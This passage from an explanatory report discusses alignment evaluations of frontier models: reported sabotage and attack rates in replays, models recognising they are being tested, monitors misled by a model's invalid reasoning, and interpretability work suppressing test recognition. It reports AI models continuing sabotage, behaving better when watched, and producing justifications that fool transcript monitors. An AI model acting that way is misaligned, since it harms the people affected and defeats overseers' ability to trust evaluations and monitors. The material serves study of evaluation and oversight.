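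The reasons Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 gave were a poorer guide to their behaviour. Both models mostly cited harm or scope in the invented exercises, but often continued the attack in the replays. The difference may be due to the point at which each test began. XenoSpectrum reports that in Anthropic's replays of the incident, a model was less likely to attack if it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had begun an attack. In other tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and that Claude Opus 4.7 never did. A developer therefore needs to test both whether a model will start harmful work and whether it will stop.

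### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may be part of why the newer Claude models attack less, whereas AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

Evaluators can look for this recognition in what a model writes during a task, or ask it afterwards what the task was for. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, treat these as separate measures, which can give very different results. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it said the exercise was at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time. The 45% may include cases where the question suggested the answer, and the 2% leaves out any recognition the model didn't write down.

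A test could overstate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are simulated and does things it wouldn't do to real people, or understate it if the model thinks someone is checking its conduct and behaves unusually well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has said it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this about a real person, and OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, so a developer can't assume that a model will say this only in tests.

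Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when a model recognises the test. Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs, which would rule out an attack rate above about 1% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. Suppose, for illustration, that it recognised the test in 90% of them and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 30 runs would then show what it does when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its attack rate in that situation would be about 10%.

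### What interpretability adds

The AISI study relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either, because both come from the models under investigation. A model's biased reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

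Interpretability could help detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. Researchers can look for internal activity that is stronger in obvious tests than in ordinary use, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's 2025 system card reports that suppression increased misaligned behaviour in some tests. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, which its scores without suppression couldn't have shown.

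The suppression might also have disturbed something else, such as a general tendency to be careful, in which case the worse behaviour would be weak evidence about recognition. If the behaviour had not changed, that might have been because the researchers missed some of the activity involved in recognition. But even an imperfect experiment of this kind can improve a forecast, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is likely to behave worse in ordinary use.

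Under Google's rules, a model that has reached the level for stealth and situational awareness can still pass the risk assessment if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Good behaviour in tests would only weakly support that judgement if the model recognised that it was being tested, so evidence about why it behaved well could decide whether Google deploys it.
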